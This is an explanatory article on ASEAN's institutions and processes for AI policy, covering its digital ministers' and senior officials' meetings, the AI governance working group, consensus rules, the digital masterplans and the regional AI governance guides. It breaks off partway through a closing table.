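# How ASEAN makes AI policy: its digital ministers, senior officials and AI governance working group

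## Who decides on digital policy in ASEAN, and by what rule

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is an intergovernmental organisation of eleven states: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Viet Nam. Five of them founded it in Bangkok in 1967, and Timor-Leste, the newest member, joined in October 2025. ASEAN has a secretariat in Jakarta but no legislature. National parliamentarians meet in an assembly, but the ASEAN Charter, the treaty that serves as ASEAN's constitution, lists that assembly as an associated entity, a category that also includes the region's bankers' association (ASEAN 2007, January 2026 reprint).

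Nobody in ASEAN can pass an AI law for the region. ASEAN's AI policy consists mostly of texts that ministers and officials agree on in meetings, which each government may or may not then carry out at home. The yearly ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN) and the officials who prepare it handle most of this work.

Under the *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007), ASEAN's highest authority is the Summit, where the heads of state or government meet twice a year. Below it are a council of foreign ministers and three Community Councils, one each for political-security, economic and socio-cultural affairs. Each Community Council oversees a set of "sectoral ministerial bodies", such as the finance ministers or the health ministers. The digital ministers' meeting, ADGMIN, is one of these bodies and belongs to the economic pillar. The science ministers, who have their own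 meeting in the same pillar, and the information ministers, who have one in the socio-cultural pillar, also have a plausible claim to AI. ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2026), issued after the digital ministers' January meeting, describes their senior officials as the "lead ASEAN sectoral body coordinating and advising on AI matters".

### The digital ministers and their officials

ASEAN's digital ministers first met in July 2001 as the Telecommunications and Information Technology Ministers Meeting (TELMIN), with a senior officials' meeting, TELSOM, to coordinate their work. In October 2019, according to ASEAN's *Major Sectoral Bodies/Committees*, the ministers agreed to become ADGMIN, and their officials became the ASEAN Digital Senior Officials' Meeting (ADGSOM). The change needed no treaty amendment, because the Secretary-General may update the Charter's list of ministerial bodies when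 the members' ambassadors in Jakarta recommend it. The old name no longer covered all the ministries' work, which had grown to include data policy, cybersecurity broadly defined, and the regulation of online platforms and content, according to *ASEAN Digital Sector*, an overview from the EU-funded support programme ARISE Plus.

Each government sends the minister responsible for digital policy, so the ministers' portfolios vary. In January 2026 Viet Nam's minister of science and technology took the chair, with Brunei's minister of transport and infocommunications as vice-chair. ADGSOM consists of directors-general, the career officials one or two steps below a minister. They agree on the texts, run the projects and meet several times a year, usually together with the ASEAN Telecommunication Regulators' Council (ATRC). The ATRC, which dates from 1995 and is older than the other two bodies,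 brings together the heads of the national telecommunications regulators. It advises the ministers and handles matters such as roaming charges and radio spectrum.

Working groups of directors form the tier below. One has coordinated cybersecurity since 2012, and another began in 2018 with the task of writing a regional framework on data governance. The working group on AI governance (WG-AI) was added later under ADGSOM. Creating a new group takes little formal procedure. For example, the senior officials discussed a proposal for one on telecommunications infrastructure in October 2025, and the ministers supported it three months later.

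ASEAN and its digital ministers' meetings have separate rotating chairs, usually held by different countries. The ASEAN chair rotates annually in the alphabetical order of the members' English names. The state that holds it presides over the Summit and the councils, but over ministerial bodies only "where appropriate". The Philippines chaired ASEAN in 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting 2026* (2026), while Viet Nam chaired both ADGMIN and ADGSOM. In 2027 the ASEAN chair passes to Singapore, according to The Star's *Asean sec-gen warns of renewed Thai-Cambodian clashes* (2026), and the digital ministers' chair passes to Brunei. A chair chooses the year's theme and runs the meetings, but has no casting vote because decisions are not ordinarily put to a vote.

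The Secretariat serves these bodies but has no authority over them. The Summit appoints the Secretary-General, who heads the Secretariat, for a single five-year term. The Secretary-General attends ministerial meetings, monitors how members carry out their agreements and reports on this each year. The Charter gives the Secretary-General no power to propose a binding rule or prosecute a member for ignoring one. Members fund the Secretariat in equal shares, so Laos pays as much as Singapore. This in effect limits the Secretariat's budget to what the poorest governments will accept.

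### One year, from proposal to endorsement

The digital bodies organise their projects in yearly "work cycles", and a project normally spends much of the year before its cycle in preparation.

A cooperation project begins with a member's proposal. At the first joint retreat of ADGSOM and the ATRC in 2026, for example, Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications (2026) submitted four projects for the 2027 cycle. Under ASEAN's general rules for cooperation projects, the proposer should use a standard template, tie the project to an agreed ASEAN plan, and explain how the project would achieve its results instead of just listing activities. Secretariat staff assess the proposal on those points and send it to the body that would sponsor the project.

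The officials meet as a Joint Working Group around the middle of the year. At the five-day 2025 session in Siem Reap, they reviewed 21 ongoing projects and discussed the proposals for 2026 (Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications, 2025). At the 2026 session, held from 29 June to 2 July, they already had full proposals and budgets for 2027 (ASEAN, 2026).

A second retreat, in the autumn, brings together the directors-general and the heads of the regulators, and its agenda covers more than projects. In Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, ASEAN (2025) reported, the officials endorsed a draft declaration on an ASEAN AI Safety Network and sent it to the national leaders, who adopted it at their summit later that month. The officials also exchanged views on the next digital masterplan and left the retreat's outcomes for the ministers to finalise in January.

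ADGSOM then meets again in the host city just before the ministers arrive. According to Vietnam News Agency, the officials held talks with outside partners in Hanoi in January 2026, while a joint working group and a governing council reviewed past cooperation and considered proposals for the next phase. At their 2025 meeting in Bangkok, the ministers approved ADGSOM's work plan and budget for the year, as Indiplomacy (2025) reported. Once a project is approved, the money goes to an implementing agency, which reports on progress and writes a completion report.

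The timetable is slow for a field that moves as fast as AI. A ministry that proposes an idea in the spring will usually wait until the following January for the ministers to endorse it, and the resulting study or workshop may take another year. But by the time ministers see a proposal, officials from every member have had several chances to object, so a dispute in front of the ministers is unlikely.

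At the sixth ADGMIN, held in Hanoi on 15 and 16 January 2026, for example, the ministers endorsed 17 projects for the 2026 work cycle. They gave new terms of reference to the ASEAN ICT Fund and the ASEAN ICT Center, which became the ASEAN Digital Fund and the ASEAN Digital Center, and welcomed a revised manual for administering projects and money. They also adopted a Hanoi Digital Declaration, welcomed the launch of a masterplan for the years to 2030, and agreed to meet next in Bandar Seri Begawan, Brunei, in January 2027.

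In their joint statement, the ministers "adopted" the declaration, "endorsed" the projects, "welcomed" new guidelines on submarine cables, on scams and on the regulation of digital platforms, and "noted" the progress of WG-AI. ASEAN has no published scale for these verbs, but they seem to range from texts the ministers make their own down to texts they have merely received. The content can be undemanding too. For example, an AI project that the ICT Fund paid for gathered companies' views and produced recommendations that the ministers described as "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks", so that each government could pick the actions that suited it.

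### What outside partners pay for and propose

ASEAN's *Funding Mechanisms and Modalities* divides project money into three categories. One is funds that the members pay into, for which only members can initiate projects. Another is money that outside partners deposit with the Secretariat, which manages it. Both the partner and the eleven members can initiate projects under this arrangement. In the last category, partners keep the money and run the programme themselves, sometimes through a hired technical team that answers to a joint steering committee.

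Japan has used the first arrangement since 2009, when it set up an ASEAN-Japan ICT Fund inside the Secretariat. By January 2025 it had contributed US$2.0 million, or about $125,000 a year, according to the *ASEAN-Japan Digital Work Plan 2025* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Of the four recent projects the ministry names, Japan proposed a symposium on open mobile-network equipment and a workshop for national cyber-emergency teams, while Indonesia proposed projects on the data that self-driving cars need to send across borders and on monitoring radio spectrum. VietnamPlus' *ASEAN, RoK agree on 30 million USD project to foster digital innovation* describes a single South Korean project worth US$30 million, fifteen times Japan's total contributions, with part of the money going to training and AI solutions.

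Each partner also has a yearly work plan with ASEAN. Most of the partners that are states or blocs, such as China and the EU, are "dialogue partners", a formal status that ASEAN's foreign ministers confer. In Hanoi the digital ministers endorsed or welcomed 2026 plans with China, Japan, South Korea, India, the United States, Russia and the EU, as well as with the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for telecommunications), the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity and the World Bank. AI appears by name in the priorities with Japan, South Korea, the United States, Russia and the EU, and the World Bank's plan includes work with WG-AI and the AI Safety Network. India's plan covers training, a regulators' conference and telecommunications equipment. ASEAN accepts help on AI from governments that are rivals elsewhere, and Canada asked in 2025 to become a partner in the digital track.

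The AI statement that ASEAN's digital ministers adopted with Japan on 15 January 2026 shows a partner's influence most clearly. The Japanese minister, Hayashi Yoshimasa, proposed the work plan for 2026 the same day, and the ASEAN side welcomed it, according to *Results of the 5th ASEAN Digital Ministers’ Meeting with Japan* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The plan includes help with developing large language models in each member state.

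The *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026) commits the two sides to cooperate on AI governance, infrastructure and training. On safety, they promise to work with WG-AI on testing, benchmarks and evaluation methods. They also agree to map ASEAN's guide on generative AI against the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI that came out of Japan's 2023 G7 presidency.

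Japan had planned some of this a year earlier. In its work plan of January 2025, the Japanese ministry said it intended to "organize the corresponding relationship" between Japan's business guidelines, the Hiroshima code and the ASEAN guide, and the joint statement repeats the phrase. The plan also spoke of encouraging ASEAN states to join two groupings that Japan backs, the Hiroshima Process Friends Group and the Global Partnership on AI. Six of the then ten members already belonged to the Friends Group. The joint statement promises only to "explore potential engagement" with both groupings. A partner can supply much of the agenda and even the wording, but every ASEAN member has to be comfortable with the text. Softer wording is what one would expect under that rule, since four of the ten had not joined the Friends Group, but neither side has published the drafting history, so it is unclear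 who asked for the change.

### Consensus, and what happens without it

Under Article 20 of ASEAN's Charter, the basic principle is that decision-making "shall be based on consultation and consensus". The Charter does not define consensus, but in practice a proposal passes when no member state objects. This is a little weaker than unanimity, since a government with doubts can stay silent and let the others proceed.

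Suppose ten ASEAN governments wanted AI developers to report serious accidents to a regional office, and the eleventh did not. The digital ministers could not outvote it. They could drop the idea, turn the duty into a recommendation the eleventh government would accept, or refer the matter to the Summit, which under Article 20(2) "may decide how a specific decision can be made" when consensus fails. In principle, the leaders could use that power to allow a vote. But the basic principle of consensus also applies to the Summit, where the same eleven states are represented, so the objecting government's leader could block a vote. Referral would bring in negotiators with more authority to trade one issue against another, but it does not guarantee a way around a veto.

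Article 20 also preserves any different method of decision that members have written into a particular ASEAN legal instrument, so a treaty could have its own voting rule if all of them agreed to it. A "serious breach" of the Charter, or non-compliance, goes to the Summit for decision. The Charter has no list of penalties and no procedure for suspending or expelling a member, and it does not specify whether the accused state takes part in the decision about itself.

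Myanmar has tested that gap since its army seized power in 2021. Fulcrum's *The Myanmar Crisis and the Challenge of Maintaining ASEAN Consensus* argues that ASEAN needs to spell out the limits of consensus, for the organisation's sake as well as Myanmar's. The diagnosis is persuasive, but amending the Charter requires consensus at the Summit and then ratification by every member, so any state that wants to keep its veto can block the change.

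Article 21 of the Charter allows some flexibility in how members implement economic commitments. If there is a consensus to do so, they may apply "a formula for flexible participation, including the ASEAN Minus X formula". Under "Minus X", the members who are ready go first and the remaining X join later. For example, if all eleven agreed to open their markets to a digital service, eight might start at once and three after a few years.

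The formula applies only to carrying out commitments that members have already adopted, so ten governments cannot use it to adopt one that the eleventh opposes. Members must also agree by consensus to use it, and it covers only economic commitments. AI clauses in a trade agreement would presumably qualify. It is much less clear whether a rule about, say, safety tests for AI models would count as "economic", even though the digital ministers sit in the economic pillar. Fulcrum notes that suggestions for using the formula more widely have so far not been adopted.

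### Guides, declarations, masterplans and treaties

ASEAN adopts almost every text by consensus, but what a government is obliged to do afterwards depends on the type of text. Four types matter for AI.

| Type | Who adopts it | Does it bind? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide | Officials draft it; the digital ministers endorse or welcome it | No. Governments and companies use what suits them | ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (2024) |
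| Declaration | The digital ministers, or the leaders at a Summit | Politically, not in law | Hanoi Digital Declaration (2026) |
| Masterplan | The digital ministers, for five years | Not in law, though it steers the choice of projects | ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2030 |
| Treaty | Member governments, by signature and their own domestic procedures | Yes, once in force | Digital Economy Framework Agreement (2026) |

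A declaration has some force. In Article 2 of the Charter, members undertake to adhere to the fundamental principles in ASEAN's declarations as well as its treaties, and leaders use declarations to give their ministers orders. When they adopted the long-term plan *ASEAN 2045* in May 2025, they told ministers and ASEAN bodies to raise money for it from members and outside sources, and the Secretary-General to report on progress every year (ASEAN, 2025). A government that then does nothing will look bad in that report, but it will not have broken a law.

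The label "framework agreement" does not reliably identify a treaty. ARISE Plus applies it to the regional frameworks on personal data protection (2016) and digital data governance (2018), yet describes them as common principles and approaches for members to follow when writing their own policies. The Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), by contrast, is a treaty. Ariffin (2026), in *ASEAN members sign digital economic framework agreement*, called it the first legally binding digital economy agreement for the whole region. Members signed it on 14 November 2026, and it is due to enter into force 180 days later, according to Ranosa-Joshi (2026), in *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*.

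Treaties at least have a procedure for when a member fails to comply. Disputes about an economic agreement are handled under ASEAN's standing protocol on dispute settlement, unless the agreement has its own arrangements. The Secretary-General monitors whether the losing side complies with the result. A member harmed by non-compliance may take the matter to the Summit, of which the losing side is also a member.

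## The digital masterplans for 2025 and 2030

A digital masterplan needs no dispute procedure because a government cannot breach it. *ASEAN's Digital Integration*, a study by the Jakarta research institute ERIA, describes such a plan as one of ASEAN's framework instruments, which members need not sign or ratify.

A masterplan gives ADGSOM a basis for choosing projects. It contains a vision for the region, a set of "desired outcomes" and, under each outcome, a list of "enabling actions", which are mostly studies, guides and shared practices. One action in the plan for 2021 to 2025 (ADM 2025), for instance, concerned the permits that companies need to dig up a road or put up a phone mast. ASEAN's timetable was to survey the members' rules first, then publish a framework, and then have the members adopt it. The survey and the framework could be regional projects in ADGSOM's yearly cycle. Each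 government was responsible for adoption and for most of the cost. ASEAN called the regional funding "relatively modest" and expected "more substantial spending" from the governments.

### A guide to AI, filed under broadband

The digital ministers adopted ADM 2025 in January 2021, in the middle of the pandemic, and its first desired outcome was a faster recovery from COVID-19. The other seven were:

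- better and wider broadband
- trusted digital services that do not harm consumers
- a competitive market in digital services
- better and more widely used e-government
- digital services that connect businesses and ease cross-border trade
- businesses and people able to take part in the digital economy
- a digitally inclusive society

Under these came 37 enabling actions. ASEAN rated 17 of them high in importance, 16 medium and 4 low.

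Only one of the 37 actions has AI in its title. Action 2.7, under the broadband outcome, was to adopt a regional policy for "best practice guidance on AI governance and ethics, IoT spectrum and technology". IoT is the "internet of things", everyday objects and machines with a network connection. Most of the explanatory text concerns an airport that has to choose among competing radio standards for such devices. Of the two sentences on AI, one links a trusted digital economy to consumers who are "confident to use AI", and the other suggests a regional guide on the governance and ethical issues of deploying it. The action had no date because ASEAN rated it medium and the timetable covered only the high-rated actions.

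The 2025 masterplan contains little else on AI. An action on data protection includes the idea of common policies for very large data collections and the use of machine learning on them. A review of technology trends predicts that AI will be "very powerful in specific problem areas" and gives instant translation and smart speakers as examples. None of the 37 actions deals with the safety of AI systems or proposes a regional body for AI.

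ASEAN produced the guide in 2024. It then went well beyond the plan, setting up WG-AI the same year and adding guidance on generative AI in 2025. It also expanded its work on online platforms. In 2021 ASEAN planned only to monitor how other jurisdictions regulated platforms, and rated even that as low in importance, but by January 2026 the ministers were welcoming regional guidelines on platform regulation. Officials can evidently add work that was not in any masterplan, as long as no member objects. A masterplan is therefore a poor predictor of ASEAN's AI policy five years later.

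### What 82 projects achieved

At their January 2026 meeting, the ministers recognised the "successful completion" of ADM 2025 and counted 82 approved projects over the five years, ASEAN reported. That is about 16 a year, close to the 17 they endorsed for 2026. They concluded that the work had transformed ASEAN into a "leading digitally connected community and economic bloc", nearly the same wording as the vision they adopted in 2021. They cited "significant outcomes and key achievements" from the plan's completion report, but their statement includes no figures from it on access, skills or adoption.

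A count of finished projects measures activity, but it doesn't show whether more people in rural Laos use the internet, because a project may be a workshop or a study. To track results, ADM 2025 called for a project team to agree on metrics with the members, measure how far the region had achieved each of the eight outcomes, and publish an annual report with remedies where work was behind. Its timetable also included a mid-term review.

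The *ASEAN Digital Outlook*, which ASEAN (2026) published in July, comes closer to measuring outcomes. The ASEAN Secretariat prepared it from data collected before October 2025, with Google among the contributors. Its country comparisons come from outside indices, three of which are useful here. The consultancy Oxford Insights scores governments on their readiness to use AI, and one part of the score covers data and infrastructure. The International Telecommunication Union's ICT Development Index combines network coverage, prices and actual use. The same agency's Global Cybersecurity Index sorts countries into tiers, with Tier 1 the best.

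| Member | AI readiness: data and infrastructure, 2021 | Same, 2024 | Change | ICT Development Index, 2025 | Cybersecurity tier, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 85.80 | 93.14 | +7.34 | 97.7 | 1 |
| Thailand | 71.21 | 77.90 | +6.69 | 91.9 | 1 |
| Malaysia | 66.34 | 77.56 | +11.22 | 95.3 | 1 |
| Brunei | 74.23 | 74.62 | +0.39 | 93.6 | 3 |
| Indonesia | 60.40 | 69.64 | +9.24 | 84.7 | 1 |
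| Viet Nam | 51.87 | 65.86 | +13.99 | 86.0 | 1 |
| Philippines | 62.44 | 62.45 | +0.01 | 78.0 | 2 |
| Cambodia | 44.87 | 51.40 | +6.53 | 77.4 | 4 |
| Laos | 50.88 | 51.36 | +0.48 | 69.7 | 4 |
| Myanmar | 42.36 | 44.69 | +2.33 | 69.7 | 3 |

The ten-member average for AI readiness rose from 61.04 to 66.86 while the plan was running, but the gap between Singapore at the top and Myanmar at the bottom grew from about 43 points to 48. Timor-Leste does not appear in the comparison.

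Research is even more concentrated. Singapore came third for AI research in the 2024 Global AI Index, a ranking of 83 countries by the news company Tortoise. Indonesia was next among ASEAN members at 24th, while the Philippines was 77th, and Brunei, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar had no rank.

The gains are hard to credit to the masterplan. The Secretariat itself notes that infrastructure indicators depend largely on where telecoms operators build and invest. Viet Nam gained 14 points and the Philippines gained nothing under the same regional plan, which suggests national policy and private investment mattered a good deal more than the 82 projects. Some members may have made better use of the regional work than others, but an index score cannot separate that from everything else a government was doing.

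The Secretariat reports that many people who live within reach of a network still do not go online, particularly in rural areas. It also cites a 2025 survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, in which only 22 per cent of scam victims in the region recovered any of their money. The share was 43 per cent in Singapore and 11 per cent in the Philippines. These findings measure outcomes, but without a figure from 2021 they cannot show whether things improved.

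The region's digital rules seem to have become less harmonised. ADM 2025 had a high-rated action on aligning digital regulation so that data could cross borders. The Outlook cites research by the Hinrich Foundation and the Nextrade Group that found a 300 per cent increase in digital regulations in the region over five years, and the Secretariat describes the resulting landscape as fragmented. GSMA (2025), the mobile operators' association, also listed fragmented regulation among the region's problems, along with gaps in skills and in mobile internet use. In slides that Development Asia (2026) posted in May, the Secretariat named "governance fragmentation", unequal infrastructure and a shortage of talent as the challenges for its work on AI and small businesses, and ADM 2025 had included actions on all three.

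### The plan for 2026 to 2030

Viet Nam led the work on the next plan, ADM 2030, as chair of the digital ministers' meeting, according to ASEAN's Secretary-General, Kao Kim Hourn, in Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam shows leading role in ASEAN's digital strategy*. The ministers launched the plan in Hanoi in January 2026. In the foreword, ASEAN (2026) says the plan "does not seek to impose obligations" on members and offers them a flexible framework for voluntary cooperation. ASEAN also presents the plan as a reference for outside partners designing their own programmes, which matters because they pay for much of the work.

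The vision is of ASEAN as "an integrated, secure, trusted, innovative, and inclusive digital community". JETRO's *ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2030* (2026), a summary from Japan's trade-promotion agency, lists the eight desired outcomes:

1. Seamless and inclusive digital infrastructure
2. Sustainable and intelligent digital government
3. An empowered, safe and inclusive digital society
4. A resilient, secured and trusted digital ecosystem
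5. A thriving innovation and start-up ecosystem
6. Smart and digitally transformed industries
7. Sustainable, green and AI-driven digital transformation
8. Digital talent and future skills

Most of the AI actions are under the seventh outcome, which also covers energy-efficient data centres and recycling. Members are to implement the 2024 guide, its generative AI expansion and the Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030. They are also to build their collective capacity through WG-AI and the AI Safety Network, write regional guidance on AI risk oversight and safety, and develop ASEAN AI standards that align with global ones. The second outcome includes using AI and data analytics in policymaking.

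| | ADM 2025 | ADM 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of AI in the plan | Part of one action under broadband, and one line under data protection | In the title of an outcome, with further actions under digital government |
| Governance and ethics | Write a regional guide | Put the guides and the roadmap into operation |
| Safety | No action | Regional guidance on risk oversight, safety and adaptive regulation |
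| Standards | None for AI | ASEAN AI standards aligned with global ones |
| Regional bodies | None for AI | WG-AI and the AI Safety Network |
| Government use of AI | No action | AI and data analytics for policymaking |
| Environment | No AI action | AI for environmental monitoring and climate resilience |
| Legal duty on members | None | None |

ADM 2030 is more serious about AI than ADM 2025. It is also harder to judge, because putting a guide into operation could mean anything from running a training course to setting a licensing condition for companies, whereas writing a guide has a clear end point.

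According to JETRO, the plan sets aside 2026 to 2028 for building foundations and running pilots, and 2029 and 2030 for consolidating and scaling up, with some work continuing after that. As before, each action has a high, medium or low priority. High-priority actions should start early, members may proceed differently on medium ones, and low ones may depend on a country's readiness and resources. JETRO's outline of the timetable has no mid-term review like the one in ADM 2025. The plan does have a five-page section on "metrics of success", although the foreword calls its targets "aspirational". One of the actions under the seventh outcome is to develop the ASEAN Digital Outlook to monitor trends. If the Secretariat repeats the same tables every year or two, it will at least have a baseline, which would be an improvement on 2021.

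In *ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting 2026*, the consultancy BowerGroupAsia (2026) describes ADM 2030 as a "signaling framework" whose effect will depend on national priorities and institutions. Those priorities already differed in January. Singapore stressed cybersecurity and resilient infrastructure, while Thailand focused on cybercrime and scams, and the Philippines on digitalising small businesses. This assessment fits the record of ADM 2025, under which some members advanced quickly and others made no progress. It may slightly understate the plan's use to poorer members, which can cite it when asking partners for funding.

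### What the Hanoi Digital Declaration adds

The ministers adopted ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) on the same day they launched ADM 2030, and the declaration gives the plan more political weight than the foreword does. In the first of its ten points, the ministers agreed that the plan "will guide both regional cooperation and the updating of national digital strategies".

The declaration uses stronger language about AI than either masterplan. The ministers recognised AI as "a new form of essential infrastructure" and compared it with the physical and digital connections that have long held the region together. They said it could become a "cognitive layer" for public services, industry, cybersecurity and climate work. They therefore want AI to help run networks, forecast which skills the workforce will need, and cut the energy that telecoms equipment uses.

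Infrastructure is a familiar subject for these ministries, most of which began by regulating telephone lines. Describing AI as infrastructure strengthens their claim to lead on it, ahead of the science or information ministers. It also shifts the discussion towards the usual questions of supply, such as who has access, how reliable it is and who pays. Those are sensible questions for the poorer members, but they leave less room for asking whether a particular system is safe enough to release at all.

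Safety appears in point 8, where the ministers agreed to deepen cooperation by "advancing policy harmonisation and strengthening collective safety efforts". WG-AI is to lead, with support from the AI Safety Network. The other items are shared practice on building AI infrastructure, real-life use cases, and "sandboxes", controlled settings where companies can test a product under a regulator's supervision.

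The call for harmonisation is the most ambitious part of the declaration and the least specific. ADM 2025 used the word for radio spectrum, telecoms rules and data flows, but not for AI. The ministers did not name the rules they want to align, set a date, or choose between common laws and common principles. Meanwhile, the members' AI policies are diverging. In the Outlook's survey of national policies, Singapore has model governance frameworks, Indonesia has an ethics circular, and Cambodia has an AI law among its priorities. Viet Nam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026, about six weeks after its minister chaired the meeting in Hanoi.

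## The working group on AI governance and what it has produced

The ministers in Hanoi chose WG-AI to lead work on AI safety and policy harmonisation. The group was less than two years old, and Singapore had shaped it from the start. Singapore's regulator, IMDA, led the writing of the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, which the digital ministers launched in Singapore on 2 February 2024. The guide recommended a working group to "drive and oversee AI governance initiatives in the region". Each member state would send representatives, who would carry out the guide's other recommendations, advise governments that wanted to adopt parts of it, and consult companies where appropriate.

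ADGSOM set up the group the following month, at a retreat with the telecoms regulators in Phnom Penh, and IMDA chairs it. In January 2025 the digital ministers widened its mandate. According to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*, the group now leads and coordinates "all vital" AI initiatives in ASEAN, including those on safety, standards and regulation. It also has to foster the region's AI industry. WG-AI therefore has the same two jobs as IMDA, which both regulates and promotes Singapore's digital sector.

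### Three lines of work, and two companies

IMDA divides the group's work into three lines:

- Frameworks and assessments: regional principles and standards, tests of trustworthy AI for particular industries, and roadmaps for putting them into practice
- Research and exchange: joint studies, for example on how AI affects livelihoods, and monitoring of new technology
- Capacity building: workshops and expert meetings for members, and contact with outside partners

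The first line of work has produced the most visible result, a guide on generative AI. In September 2025, IMDA listed only two projects for the group: that guide and the 2024 guide, which predates the group.

WG-AI held its fourth meeting in Singapore in June 2025, alongside a Microsoft seminar on "the new AI economy". Its fifth, in September, coincided with an executive course on AI policy that involved Google and Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy. IMDA names Microsoft and Google as partners, along with the United States, China, the EU, UNESCO and the ASEAN Foundation. These events train officials from smaller ministries and give the companies access to the people who write guidance on their products. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much that access has changed the guidance.

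Companies could also contribute through the Public-Private Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, the project behind the "adaptable guidance" that the ministers noted in Hanoi. The EU-ASEAN Business Council, a lobby for European companies, also presented a report on responsible AI to the Hanoi meeting, according to ASEAN (2026).

The group's programme for 2026 is less clear. The ministers described the group as ASEAN's focal point on AI for outside partners and industry, and the work plans with Japan and the World Bank give it a part in testing and other joint work. DPEX Network's *ASEAN's New AI and Data Frameworks Push Connectivity to Intelligence* also credits WG-AI with a regional framework for testing and benchmarking AI, the "ASEAN Safety Test". This would be a large step beyond writing guides, but the ministers' joint statement does not mention it, so it may be only a plan.

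It is also unclear how often WG-AI met in 2026. When the senior officials' joint working group met at the end of June, ASEAN reported side meetings on network security and radio spectrum, but no WG-AI meeting. WG-AI may well have met separately, as it did in 2025.

### What the 2024 guide expects of companies and governments

IMDA consulted widely on the 2024 guide. Superamanian (2026), in *ASEAN's AI Strategy and guidance for Member Countries*, lists input from all the member states, industry, and partners including the United States, China, the EU and the International Telecommunication Union. The drafters also drew on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI. Even so, the guide looks much like the Model AI Governance Framework that Singapore published in 2020, and its four main components have the same names as that framework's four parts.

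The guide covers "traditional" AI, such as systems that assess credit risk or recommend products, as opposed to generative AI. It has seven principles:

- transparency and explainability
- fairness and equity
- security and safety
- human-centricity
- privacy and data governance
- accountability and integrity
- robustness and reliability

The four components turn these into steps for a company. An employer that wants to use AI to screen job applications, for example, would first decide who is responsible for the system, and might set up an ethics advisory board. It would then assess the risks, using a template in the annex, and decide how closely people should be involved. With a "human in the loop", a recruiter makes each decision with the system's help. With a "human over the loop", the recruiter supervises and can step in, and with a "human out of the loop", the system decides alone. The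 employer would then check that the data used for training and testing represents the people who will apply. Finally, it would tell applicants that it uses AI and help its staff adapt.

The guide recommends that companies using AI test it regularly for bias and correct any they find. In this example the employer would have to act, even if it had bought the system, because the guide places the duty on the "deployer". The guide is more lenient on explanations. If nobody can explain how a "black box" model reached its decision, the company may instead explain the decision's effect or document that the system gives consistent results.

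The guide recommends that national governments train workers, support AI start-ups, invest in research, raise public awareness, and promote tools that help businesses apply the guide. None of these five measures requires a new law or an inspector. At the regional level, the guide recommends creating the working group, adapting the guide to generative AI, and compiling a compendium of cases showing how organisations had applied it. ASEAN had done the first two within a year.

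### What the generative AI guide adds

The 2024 guide already included a list of six risks from generative AI:

1. Mistakes, and a human manner that leads users to trust the system too much
2. Factually wrong answers and disinformation
3. Deepfakes, impersonation, fraud and other malicious uses
4. Infringement of intellectual property
5. Leaks of private or confidential information
6. The spread of biases embedded in the system

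WG-AI drafted the follow-up guide during 2024. By October each government was consulting its own companies, academics and others on the draft, as The Phnom Penh Post reported from a workshop in Cambodia. Officials there were particularly worried about deepfakes and cited a Hong Kong company that had lost US$25.6 million to a scam using one. The *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI* came out on 17 January 2025, about ten months after the group's creation. That is quick for ADGSOM, where project approval alone can take most of a year.

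According to IMDA, the expanded guide contains policy recommendations on the six risks and also "explores" frontier and systemic risks from highly advanced models. Frontier risks are generally dangers that come with the newest capabilities, such as help with a cyberattack. Systemic risks are harms that spread through an economy or society, for instance because many services depend on the same model. The word "explores" suggests that the guide treats these risks more tentatively than the original six. Most developers of such models are in the United States and China, so ASEAN governments have little direct control over how the models are trained.

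The expanded guide also recommends that safety measures be proportionate and "regionally interoperable". National governments would have to act on this. If Thailand and Malaysia both required labels on AI-generated images, for example, their regulators would need to accept the same label, or companies would face two sets of rules.

### Whether anyone uses the guides

There is little evidence on whether the 2024 guide has changed what organisations do. Its annex describes measures taken by six organisations: the Philippine conglomerate Aboitiz, the consultancy EY, the Indonesian app company Gojek, the health-technology firm UCARE.AI, and two Singapore government bodies, the Smart Nation Group and the Ministry of Education. Because all six introduced their measures before the guide came out, their examples show that its advice is practicable but not that anyone has acted on it.

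Officials cite the guides. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2026, the Secretary-General called the 2024 guide a "baseline standard" for the region, and Japan has agreed to map the generative AI guide against the Hiroshima code. However, there seems to be no public count of the companies or ministries that follow either guide. The proposed compendium of cases would have helped, but IMDA did not list one among the group's projects in September 2025.

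Critics object that the guides are voluntary and too friendly to business. The opinion piece *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (Modern Diplomacy, 2026) calls for binding rules instead, and urges the Philippines to champion an initiative that would do more for the members least ready for AI. The friendliness to business is deliberate, since Superamanian, who heads the Secretariat's digital economy division, describes the guide's approach as "market driven".

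The people behind these texts have defended the approach, though not in reply to a particular critic. At the Phnom Penh workshop, Khov Makara, a secretary of state in Cambodia's telecommunications ministry, argued that governance has to be agile enough to change with the technology, and that it means managing the whole AI ecosystem rather than imposing rigid regulations. ASEAN's Responsible AI Roadmap, also published in 2025, makes the more practical argument that "top-down, normative approaches seldom deliver results in ASEAN" because the members differ so much in money, institutions and priorities.

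That is a reasonable argument against a single detailed law for countries as different as Singapore and Laos, but a weaker excuse for not knowing who uses the guides. ASEAN could ask companies that follow a voluntary guide to declare it, and governments to report each year on how they have used it, without making anything compulsory.

### Who else works on AI

WG-AI has a mandate to coordinate, but several of ASEAN's main AI texts began elsewhere.

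| Text | Date | Who led the work | Who adopted or endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | February 2024 | IMDA | Digital ministers |
| Statement on Artificial Intelligence | June 2024 | The science ministers' track | Science ministers |
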